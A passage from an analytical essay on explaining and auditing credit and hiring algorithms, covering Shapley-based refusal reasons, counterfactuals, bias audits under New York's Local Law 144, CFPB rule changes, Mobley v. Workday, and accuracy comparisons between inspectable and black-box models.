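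Ranking reasons by their separate effects also sometimes fails. Shanklin and colleagues point out that some penalties apply if either of two faults is present. When an applicant has both, fixing one changes nothing, so each seems to have no effect, although together they may have caused the refusal. The applicant would need to know about both.

### From shares to reasons for refusal

US lenders must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit, and they usually pick these from a list of stock phrases known as reason codes, such as "balances too high compared with limits". Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a method they developed at Wells Fargo for choosing the reasons. The lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would accept, uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference in log-odds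 between the two applicants among the facts about them, and reports the facts with the largest shares. They reject LIME for this purpose because a straight-line approximation around the refused applicant may be badly wrong for an accepted one.

A model may use several measures of the same thing, so the lender must group them before matching them to reasons for refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats a borrower's card limit, balance and percentage of the limit in use as one block, because changing the balance alone would make the three figures inconsistent. The method compares each refused applicant with 50 people who only just passed, and averages the results. With six blocks, each comparison takes 64 runs of the model, or 3,200 per applicant. The block with the largest share becomes the leading reason, but someone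 must still decide whether to tell the applicant that his balance is too high or his limit too low.

The choice of reference applicant can matter more than the arithmetic. Nair and colleagues say lenders commonly use an applicant with very high values on everything. They suggest that percentiles such as the median are more reasonable, and also discuss using the nearest point at which the model would accept the applicant. On the scorecard with the interaction, two kinds of applicant pass narrowly. One has low balances, a missed payment and a short history, and scores 560. Compared with her, the man differs only in his balances, which account for the whole 90-point gap. The other has high balances, no missed payment and a long history, and scores 570. Compared with this person, the man loses 70 points for the missed payment and 30 for his short history, and his balances are not a reason.

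Sudjianto and Burakov found the same problem in simulated credit files. They compared refused applicants first with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, then with the people in that group whose files the model treated most like the applicant's. The leading reason for refusal changed for 32% of applicants. One applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of his card limit. The random sample also used 53% on average, so late payment was the leading reason. Everyone in the more similar group had paid late too, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so his card debt became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

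Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the pass mark, because the letter should tell the applicant where he fell short. This rules out comparing him with an ideal customer, but references at 560 and 570 can still lead to different reasons. A lender could therefore choose the reference that produces the least embarrassing reason, and every number in its calculation would still be correct. To prevent this, the lender could commit to a rule for choosing references before it sees any applications.

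### Searching for the nearest acceptance

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing anything up. The lender looks for a changed version of the applicant's file that the model would accept, and tells him what the changes were. With three yes-or-no facts, it can try every combination. With dozens of facts that can take any value, it needs a search. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered file x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

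λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, x′ is an altered version of it, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, and y′ is the target score the applicant needs. The first part penalises altered files that miss the target, and the second penalises those that are far from the real file. The computer finds the best x′ for a given λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. If it starts from several random points, it may find different answers, and the lender can report more than one.

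The result depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each fact by how far people in the data typically are from the median for that fact, then add up the results. Suppose incomes typically differ from the median by £10,000 and card debts by £1,000. A pay rise of £15,000 then counts as 1.5, and paying off £3,000 of debt counts as 3. If either would be enough, the search selects the pay rise, although most people would find it easier to pay off the debt. The measure is based on how much people in the data vary, so it is a poor guide to what one applicant can manage. It does tend to produce answers that change only a few facts, which makes them easier to explain.

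Without further limits, the search can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from data in which race was recorded as 0 or 1. Their first attempt gave students races of 0.3 and −1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1 but kept the original measure of distance, one student needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Rescaling the distances fixed this. In a second experiment, on diabetes risk, they also kept every value within the range found in the data.

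For some black students, the corrected search found that their predicted grade would have been average if they had scored higher on the entrance exam and been white. This was useless as advice, but it proved that the model used race. A model may also use race when no counterfactual includes it, because each counterfactual shows only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

A lender that wants to give advice has to set more limits on the changes it suggests. It can hold fixed anything the applicant cannot change, such as age, and allow a credit history only to get longer. Some facts also change together, and Wachter and colleagues suggest, for example, combining a change of income with a change of career. They think lenders would find it too hard to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public, and their own method treats facts as independent. That assumption makes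 the method better suited to finding errors in a file, where one wrong entry need not affect the others, than to predicting what happens when somebody changes his life.

The smallest change that would get the man with 470 points accepted is paying down his cards. If he can't afford to, he can wait until the missed payment drops off his record and his credit history passes five years, which would raise his score to 570. A letter listing both options would partly answer Rudin's objection that the reported change may not be the easiest one, although people can't always follow such advice.

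### Pairing a scorecard with a complex correction

Some designers try to keep most of each decision readable. The penalised logistic tree regression described earlier is readable throughout. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* instead adds a black box to a scorecard and measures how much each part contributes. The scorecard is a logistic regression that gives each applicant a probability of default, p. Gradient boosting then learns to predict the scorecard's errors. The final estimate is p + α × c, where c is the predicted error and α is a weight that limits the correction.

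The weight is largest where the scorecard is least certain, which is at a probability of 50%. On survey data from East Africa, the settings that worked best made it 0.2 + 0.6 × 4p(1 − p), so it runs from 0.2 for a near-certain case to 0.8 at 50%. The "interpretability ratio" then gives the readable share of the result:

ρ = p / (p + |α × c|)

If the correction is zero, the ratio is 1. The study calls a prediction fully interpretable at 0.9 or above, partially interpretable from 0.7 to 0.9, and driven by machine learning below 0.7, but describes these limits as only indicative. For predictions in the lowest band, it uses SHAP to explain the correction and the scorecard to explain the rest.

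The woman who wanted to repair her roof had an estimated default risk of 40%, and the bank's cut-off was 25%. With these settings her α is 0.776. If the boosted trees predict that the scorecard has overestimated her risk by 20 percentage points, the correction is −15.5 points, her final estimate is 24.5%, and she gets the loan. (This example omits the study's last step, which rescales the estimates to match real default rates.) Her ratio is 0.40 / 0.555, or 0.72, so the decision counts as partially interpretable, even though the scorecard alone would have refused her and the boosted trees, which nobody can read, reversed that result.

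The ratio also depends on which outcome the model predicts, as the study acknowledges. If an applicant has a 5% risk of default and the correction adds two percentage points, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.07, or 0.71. If the same risk is expressed as a 95% chance of repayment, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.97, or 0.98, and the decision becomes fully interpretable although nothing about it has changed. A lender could give applicants more useful information by running the scorecard alone and telling them whether it would have reached the same decision.

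## The case for judging systems by tests of their results

A bank could show the woman with the leaking roof its whole formula, or write her an accurate letter about her refusal, and she still wouldn't know whether its scores predict who repays. People who hold the third view would settle that first. They ask whether a system's decisions are accurate, fair to different groups, and all produced by one fixed procedure. A lender or employer can show all three by testing, and on this view neither a readable model nor a letter can replace the tests. Writers support parts of this view for different reasons, and some would not accept all of it.

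### Evidence that a system works

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should ask for evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate at the task they use it for. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they give lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. They rely on trials, partly because many treatments that made sense in theory turned out not to work. London thinks that insisting on interpretable models could make diagnoses less accurate and benefit patients little.

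A lender can collect similar evidence. If it gives 1,000 loans to people with an estimated default risk of 10%, about 100 of them should default. But researchers in a drug trial also follow patients who did not get the drug, whereas a lender doesn't learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid. If it rejects everyone with an estimated risk above 25%, it can't discover that half of them had a true risk of 15% unless it lends to a few of them as an experiment. Employers have the same problem with candidates they don't hire. Another difference is that doctors and patients want the same result, while a lender can profit from a model that is accurate overall even if most of its mistakes harm one group.

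### Proof that everyone faced the same rule

Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, start from the limits of publishing a program. Experts often miss faults in code they can read, and a published program doesn't prove that the bank ran it on a particular application. Testing from outside has limits too, because a tester can try only a tiny share of all possible applications. They would have designers build the evidence into the system. For a bank, it could work like this:

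1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes a "commitment", a string of characters computed from its scoring rule. The string doesn't reveal the rule, but the bank can't later produce a different rule that matches it.
2. The bank commits to each applicant's data in the same way.
3. With each decision it issues a zero-knowledge proof. This lets anyone verify that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that decision, without seeing either.
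4. If a court needs to examine the rule, the bank reveals it in confidence, and the court checks that it matches the string.

Kroll and colleagues call the result "procedural regularity". The woman would know that the bank had not changed its rule after seeing her name, but not whether the rule was any good. A rule that deducted points for living in a poor district would also pass. Kroll and colleagues treat discrimination as a separate problem that designers have to address.

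### The standard for people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues object that critics ask more of machines than of people. When a recruiter rejects a candidate for lack of experience, nobody asks what happened in the recruiter's brain, even though the reasons people give often have little to do with what led to their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues think machины should meet the same standard as people and give reasons in everyday terms, since no human could provide an account of the internal calculation behind a decision.

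This is a good argument against allowing only readable models. It is a weaker argument for not requiring reasons at all, because a candidate can at least ask a recruiter for her reasons. There are also grounds for treating software and recruiters differently. A prejudiced recruiter affects candidates at one company, but a vendor may sell the same faulty software to thousands. Software is also easier to test. An employer can run 1,000 CVs through it twice, changing only the names, and compare the scores, which it could hardly do with a recruiter. It seems reasonable to demand more testing of software for this reason alone.

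Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, doubt that looking inside a system makes anyone answerable for it. Disclosure changes little if the people who notice a fault have no power over the company. A company can also hide important facts among unimportant ones, and a description of a model goes out of date when the company retrains it. They would instead examine the whole arrangement of people, data, software and institutions. Their criticism gives supporters of testing only limited help, because it applies to a published test as much as to a published formula, and someone must still be able to act on what the test shows.

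### What a regulator should check

A regulator has that power, but it may be unable to understand a lender's model. *Unpacking the Black Box*, by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, describes the regulator's choice as a game with the lender. The regulator first decides which simple summaries of a model it will accept. The lender then chooses the model it likes best among those with an acceptable summary. The summary is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few facts, so the regulator controls how scores depend on those facts and the lender controls everything else.

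One of their examples involves a company and its hiring manager. With invented numbers, suppose half the candidates have a degree and 30% have a gap in their CV, and the two are unrelated. The manager's software adds 10 points for a degree and subtracts 8 for a gap, because this predicts performance best. Women have more gaps, so the company would prefer to subtract only 2. The company can understand the role of only one fact, and it measures its loss as the average squared difference between the scores candidates receive and the scores it would prefer.

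| The company's policy | Points lost for a gap | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only a score based on degrees | 0 | 0.84 |
| Allow the software and check how it uses degrees | 8 | 7.56 |
| Allow the software and check how it uses gaps | 2 | 0 |

The loss is the squared error in the deduction, times 0.3 × 0.7. Degrees account for more of the variation in scores than gaps do, so a general-purpose explanation method would report on degrees. But the company and the manager already agree about degrees, and checking them is worse than banning the software. Checking the gaps is better than a ban. Written as a formula, the last section's rule is that the regulator should allow complex models if:

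error in summarising (lender's model − regulator's ideal) < error in summarising (regulator's ideal)

In the example, the facts about gaps fully describe the disagreement, so the left side is zero. If the regulator and the lender disagree only about which borrowers matter most, no restriction is needed, because the best estimate of each borrower's risk is the same for both. This assumes the lender has enough data to estimate everyone's risk well.

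Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 US credit files from people who opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables to predict default within two years, and it approved anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying. The imaginary regulator wanted smaller differences between ethnic minorities and the majority. It could check either the five variables that best predicted repayment (the general summary) or the five that best predicted minority status (the targeted summary).

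| The lender's model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unchecked | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Linear regression on five variables | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with a general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted summary | About 0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted check removed the gap, and the model still predicted better than the simple one. However, the simple model was a weak baseline because it was purely linear, and the comparison included no binned scorecard or explainable boosting machine. The result supports targeted checks over a crude ban, but not over inspectable models in general. The hypothetical regulator also had the lender's data and knew exactly which model it wanted, which is true of few real regulators.

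A regulator could fine lenders whose loans turn out badly instead of relying on summaries. Blattner and colleagues think this would help, but not enough. Bad outcomes show up late, and a regulator can't easily tell whether a bad model or a bad economy caused them. Lenders that fear fines for bad luck may also become too cautious.

### How a bias audit works

A bias audit requires only a count of the people the model selects, not a summary of the model. Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for another job at the warehouse, and the software shortlists 30 of the men and 14 of the women. The selection rates are 25% for men and 17.5% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an "impact ratio" of 0.70.

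US employment law has a rule of thumb for this ratio, called the four-fifths rule. A ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look because it suggests "disparate impact", meaning that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, and a higher one doesn't rule it out. The numbers here are so small that two more women on the shortlist would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8.

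The ratio does not measure whether the software picks good workers. A program that ranked candidates at random would be useless, but with enough candidates its ratio would usually be near 1. An employer would also need to test accuracy to support the third view's claims.

### New York's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use it to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results by sex and race, and tell candidates about the software. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, so an employer whose software selects one group at half the rate of another complies if it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other laws.

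*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what happened in the first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

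These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of two employers using identical software, one can fall outside the law because it says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law.

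Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer might withhold an audit because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could serve as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit. The study can't prove that employers held back bad results, but its findings fit that explanation.

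Gaps in the data can also make results look better. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason. Gerchick et al. (2025), who collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, warn that missing information about candidates' sex or race could hide breaches of the four-fifths rule. Suppose half of the 80 women at the warehouse did not state their sex, and the software shortlisted four of those 40. The auditor would see ten of the other 40 women on the shortlist, a rate of 25%, and report a ratio of 1 instead of 0.70. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the city's rules also let auditors exclude past periods if they disclose it, and do not specify how auditors get access to the software or what evidence they collect.

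New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to start investigations, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

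The department has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the department's enforcement in general to be more aggressive under a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission.

New York's experience is stronger evidence against this law than against testing. Lawmakers could require vendors to test their products, keep a public register of the employers that use them, and set a ratio below which an employer must justify itself. The city instead relied on candidates to find the audits and avoid biased employers. The students often found nothing, even after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Ananny and Crawford had warned against relying on individuals in this way, since being able to look doesn't let them force anyone to change.

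### What a good average leaves out

Even a well-enforced test can't help a person whom the system judges wrongly. Suppose a bank decides on 10,000 applications and gets 300 wrong because a credit agency mixed up people's files. That is 97% accuracy, which might be better than any loan officer could manage. If the mix-ups affect women and men equally, a bias audit won't reveal them. Kroll's proofs would also succeed, because the bank did apply its fixed rule to the data it had committed to, even though in those 300 cases the data belonged to somebody else.

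Defenders of testing can rightly reply that the bank could learn how many files were wrong by checking a random sample, but not by sending each applicant a letter. The bank could then make the agency improve its records. But the 300 applicants would still need to see their data to find the errors in their own files. Disclosure can't replace testing either, because a woman who receives an accurate reason for her refusal can't tell from it whether the bank refuses women more often than men.

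Testing by group also requires the bank to know each borrower's group. In their credit study, Blattner and colleagues had to estimate this from people's names and neighbourhoods. Such estimates may be good enough to show a large difference across thousands of borrowers, but they will put many individuals in the wrong group.

### Who can sue over results

A test matters more if the law attaches consequences to a bad result. For almost fifty years, US credit rules recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a lending practice that harmed a protected group could break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act even if the lender did not mean to discriminate. The practice was allowed if it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet as well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these rules, removed the test from its Regulation B, effective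 21 July 2026.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* sets out the CFPB's reasoning. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB takes these words to refer to the lender's reasons, not the effects of its decisions. It also fears that liability for effects would push lenders to balance approvals by race, which might be unconstitutional. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by consumer advocates, replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted claims based on effects.

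The new rule still bars a lender from using a neutral-looking fact as a stand-in for race, but only if the lender intends to favour or harm a group. Requiring intent makes a black box harder to challenge, because a boosted model may use a customer's shopping habits in a way that tracks race without anyone at the bank intending it. Statistics can reveal the pattern, but a plaintiff would need other evidence, such as internal emails, to prove intent. The CFPB did not change the lender's duty to give applicants reasons for a refusal, so federal credit rules now support the second view of accountability more than the third.

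Lenders still have reasons to test. The Fair Housing Act allows claims based on effects for mortgages and for loans to repair or improve a home, but it doesn't cover credit cards. New York and several other states have their own laws. Private plaintiffs can also argue that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation, and the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the CFPB's rule.

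Job applicants are using federal law to sue over results in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in California. Derek Mobley and three others say that screening software from Workday, a vendor, discriminated against them. Mobley's own claims concern disparate impact by race, age and disability. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a ruling of 22 June 2026 by Judge Rita Lin. She let claims under California's employment law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its headquarters there. She held that a vendor can be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. She also allowed a claim that the software picks up signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim about discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural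 grounds, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

The case has since turned to whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday opposed nationwide classes that it said could include millions of people. It also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 who had joined the age claim. Workday calls itself a "software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three features in dispute, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

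If that is right, a court may have no single system whose selection rates it could test, only thousands of versions, many with too few applicants for reliable statistics. If the versions work in much the same way, testing them one employer at a time could miss a pattern that would be obvious if they were tested together. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group. An applicant can hardly answer that without records held by Workday and the employers.

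## Whether inspectable credit models predict worse

The three camps disagree partly about whether inspectable models predict worse than black boxes. Anyone with loan data can test this by training one of each on the same past loans, using both to rank borrowers outside that data, and comparing the AUCs. The difference is the accuracy a lender gives up by using the inspectable model. Rudin expects it to be close to zero for most lending data, while defenders of complex models expect it to be large enough to matter.

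Whether inspectable models predict worse than black boxes depends on which inspectable model the researchers choose. Many use plain logistic regression, which can't capture a risk that falls and then rises again as card use increases. A scorecard or an explainable boosting machine can, so a black box's advantage over plain regression may come only from patterns that these inspectable models would also capture.

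Older studies mostly compared black boxes with logistic regression. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on several credit data sets. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, methods that combine many models raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. In 2018 the credit-score company FICO held a competition to explain black boxes trained on home-equity loans, and Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. According to INSEAD Knowledge, an earlier model of loan defaults was simple enough for an average bank customer to understand and was less accurate than a comparable black box by less than 1%.

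### Lending Club and Taiwan

Schwartz and colleagues trained their models on Lending Club loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from roughly the next three years, which is close to what a real lender does. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted. With all 87 inputs, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.665, XGBoost (a popular program for gradient boosting) had 0.669, and the explainable boosting machine had 0.674. With only the 20 most influential inputs, the explainable boosting machine had 0.672 and XGBoost had 0.664. Inputs beyond the top ten added little.

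On these figures, a lender would lose no predictive performance by choosing the readable model. But the researchers wanted to simplify models rather than find the best one, and they did not tune the three original models extensively. A carefully tuned XGBoost might have matched or outperformed the readable model. The researchers' other inspectable model, penalised logistic tree regression, did worse than XGBoost.

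The Lending Club data also made the task easier for simple models, because one of the two strongest inputs was the borrower's FICO score, which already summarizes a credit history. Someone inspecting the finished boosting machine could see how much the FICO score counted, but not how FICO had calculated it.

The hybrid study found a much larger gap in data on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted the next month. The AUC was 0.719 for logistic regression, 0.775 for XGBoost, and 0.776 for the hybrid, which adds a boosted correction to the regression. The hybrid's lead of 0.001 over XGBoost could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.004 to 0.006), but its lead of 0.057 over logistic regression is unlikely to be (0.048 to 0.066).

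The logistic regression in this study was better built than most. The researchers used weights of evidence, as a scorecard does, and dropped facts that predicted little. But they required the bins to be monotonic, so predicted risk could only rise or only fall as a fact's value increased. They also included no interactions between facts and did not test an explainable boosting machine. Some of the 0.057 gap may therefore come from curves and pairwise interactions that a person could read, but the study can't show how much.

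The hybrid also had a better Brier score than logistic regression on a second data set, from East Africa, but mostly because of how the researchers had trained the regression. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The hybrid scored 0.085 and the regression 0.158. However, the researchers had trained the regression as if both outcomes were equally common, which distorts its probabilities. When they rescaled its estimates to match the real rates, its score fell to 0.088.

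Forbidding implausible patterns restricts a model less than requiring it to be fully readable. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe a test on Lending Club data in which they and their co-authors required XGBoost to follow financial common sense, for example that a higher income should not raise the estimated risk. Accuracy fell only "in the second decimal", which could mean a loss of 0.01 or several times that. The restriction also moved individual estimates towards the average. The restricted model gave higher risk estimates to some borrowers whom the unrestricted model had rated as safe, often young people with higher incomes, and lower estimates to some people who later defaulted. A model restricted in this way still has too many trees for anyone to read, so the lender loses some accuracy and still doesn't have a glass-box model.

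### Comparisons across many data sets

One data set can favour either kind of model by luck. Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and others compared readable models with black boxes on 90 data sets from many fields. The best black box scored higher on 62 of them, or 69%. Its lead was usually small, but on a few data sets it was very large. INSEAD Knowledge overstates the readable models' performance when it says that a readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of the data sets. The researchers limited the readable models to about seven rules or terms, so a forty-line scorecard might have done better.

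*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison for credit, ran 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data, with between 1,000 and 532,428 borrowers each. It also tested a new kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, which is a neural network that its developers train once on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. A lender gives the model a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, and the model predicts outcomes for new applicants without further training. Its predictions depend on the original training and on the whole table of past borrowers, so the lender has no formula of its own to publish.

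The best of these models, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, the strongest boosting program, had 0.750 and logistic regression had 0.715. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 data sets, so its average lead of about 0.05 is unlikely to be due to one unusual sample. XGBoost averaged only 0.725. It trailed CatBoost by more than twice as much as it led logistic regression, so a lender that adopts a black box won't necessarily get the accuracy of the best one.

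The logistic regression in this comparison was not a scorecard. The researchers replaced missing numerical values with the median, whereas a scorecard would put them in their own bin, and they fitted one straight line to each numerical variable. When a data set had more than 99 variables, they first combined them into at most 99 new ones, which would make even a simple model hard to read. They tested no explainable boosting machine or other additive model, although they note that other researchers have built inspectable credit models that often lose little accuracy.

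| Data | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, all inputs | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 (XGBoost) |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | Not tested | 0.775 (XGBoost) |
| Average of 14 credit data sets | 0.715 | Not tested | 0.750 (CatBoost), 0.764 (TabPFN-3) |

The large gaps appear in the two rows where nobody tested the strongest kind of inspectable model. They are good evidence that plain logistic regression predicts less accurately, but much weaker evidence that inspectable models in general do.

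*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison, but with health data. It uses survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify those who had had a heart attack. In the main test, the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and a foundation model called TabICL 0.8440. Logistic regression also did well, at 0.8405, so health surveys may be easier for readable models than Taiwanese card data. The result suggests that an explainable boosting machine can predict about as well as foundation models, but a lender would have to repeat the test on loans.

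A lender that has tried only one scorecard and found it inadequate can't conclude that it needs a black box, because another inspectable model might do better. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven inspectable methods on 79 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. They found no stable ranking and could not reliably predict from a data set's properties which method would do best.

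### Why the gap is often small

Defaults caused by chance limit every model's accuracy and narrow the gap between models. Suppose half of all defaults come from misfortunes, such as a sudden illness, that strike borrowers at random. No model can do better than guessing at telling these borrowers apart from those who repay, so the AUC for them is 0.5. Suppose that for the other defaulters a black box reaches 0.90 and a scorecard 0.84. The overall AUCs are the averages, 0.70 and 0.67. The random defaults have halved the black box's lead, from 0.06 to 0.03, and no improvement in the model can remove their effect.

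The gap also shrinks when a few facts provide most of the information. In the Lending Club data, these included the FICO score, loan size, the borrower's income, and debt as a share of income. Largely the same facts mattered most in all three original models. When each of those facts has a fairly smooth effect, a complex model can predict little better than a simple one.

In the health study, the choice of facts affected accuracy far more than the choice of model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues initially included two facts that doctors usually record only after finding heart disease. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, while the ten remaining models differed by less than 0.005. The equivalent mistake in lending would be to predict defaults from a note that the account had gone to debt collectors. A lender that compared a black box with this note against a scorecard without it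 would wrongly attribute the gain in accuracy to the black box's complexity.

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr have a more general argument for expecting good simple models. They call the set of all models that predict almost as well as the best one the "Rashomon set", after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set is large, a simple model is probably somewhere in it. Suppose a share r of all possible models belongs to the set, and N simple models are scattered at random among all the possible ones. The chance that at least one simple model is in the set is:

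1 − (1 − r)^N

If one model in a thousand is good enough and there are 5,000 simple ones, the chance that at least one simple model is good enough is 99.3%. If only one in a million is good enough, the chance falls to 0.5%. Noise makes more models good enough because it shrinks the differences between good models and mediocre ones. This is why Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that simple models are scattered at random. Simple models resemble each other and may all miss the same pattern. If a million models predicted default well but all depended on a combination of four facts, none of them would be a short scorecard. A lender also can't count all possible models to find out how large the set of good ones is. Semenova and colleagues suggest that the set is probably large if very different methods perform about equally well. The three methods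 on the Lending Club data were within 0.01 of each other, so a search for a simple model looked worthwhile there. The methods differed more on the Taiwanese data, so a search looked less promising, though it could still succeed.

### When complex models pull ahead

Interactions are the clearest case. A high card balance may matter little if the borrower pays it off every month, but a great deal if they pay only the minimum. An explainable boosting machine can include a table for that pair of facts, so it predicts worse only when there are many such pairs or when three or more facts act together. Schwartz and colleagues added up to nine tables of pairs to their boosting machine, and the largest improvement on any of their measures was 0.4%. One table suggested that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default than those with low salaries and large loans. The researchers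 thought this contradicted basic financial reasoning, so a lender might drop the table even if it slightly improved predictions.

When data are scarce, boosted trees lose most or all of their advantage over logistic regression, but TabPFN-3, a foundation model that has already learned from other tables, stays ahead. Baesens and colleagues cut their larger data sets down to 750 borrowers each and found an AUC of 0.700 for TabPFN-3, 0.677 for CatBoost, which uses boosted trees, and 0.673 for logistic regression. They also removed defaulters until only one borrower in 400 defaulted. TabPFN-3 then scored 0.718, logistic regression 0.689 and CatBoost 0.683. A new lender with few past loans therefore gains little from training its own boosted trees, but it may gain from using a foundation model.

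Lenders most often say they need complex models for people with thin files, meaning little recorded credit history. The hybrid study examined a similar group, people with little education, no mobile phone or no formal job, in its East African data, where the models predict whether a person has a bank account. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.856 for this group and logistic regression 0.782, a gap of 0.074, compared with 0.019 for everyone. But only about 37 of the 1,559 people in the group (2.4%) had an account. The confidence intervals run from 0.785 to 0.923 for XGBoost and from 0.700 to 0.852 for logistic regression, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger.

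Complex models may have their best chance of predicting better than scorecards when the data are records of individual payments. A year of bank transactions is a long sequence of dates, amounts and names, and someone has to summarize it before a scorecard can use it. An analyst might think of "rent paid late three times" but miss a pattern in how spending changes before payday. Baesens and colleagues point to PRAGMA, a model trained on banking transactions and customers' event histories, and attribute its reported gains to the richness of this data. Their own comparison used ordinary tables, so we can't tell from it how far a scorecard would fall behind on raw transactions.

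### What an AUC point is worth

Lenders care about money, and AUC doesn't measure it directly. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for $10,000 loans, and 1,000 of them would default. The lender approves the 7,000 with the lowest estimated risk. The example assumes that scores follow one bell curve for applicants who would repay and another of the same width for those who would default.

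| AUC | Defaults among 7,000 loans | Loans the lender could make at the same default rate as in the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 418 | 7,000 |
| 0.73 | 403 | About 7,245 |
| 0.78 | 328 | About 8,200 |

If a default costs the lender $5,000 and a repaid loan earns $500, a one-point gain in AUC, which replaces 15 defaulters with 15 borrowers who repay, is worth $82,500, or about 0.12% of the $70 million lent. Six points, roughly the gap in the Taiwanese data, are worth $495,000, or 0.7%. XGBoost's lead over logistic regression on the Lending Club data would prevent about five defaults.

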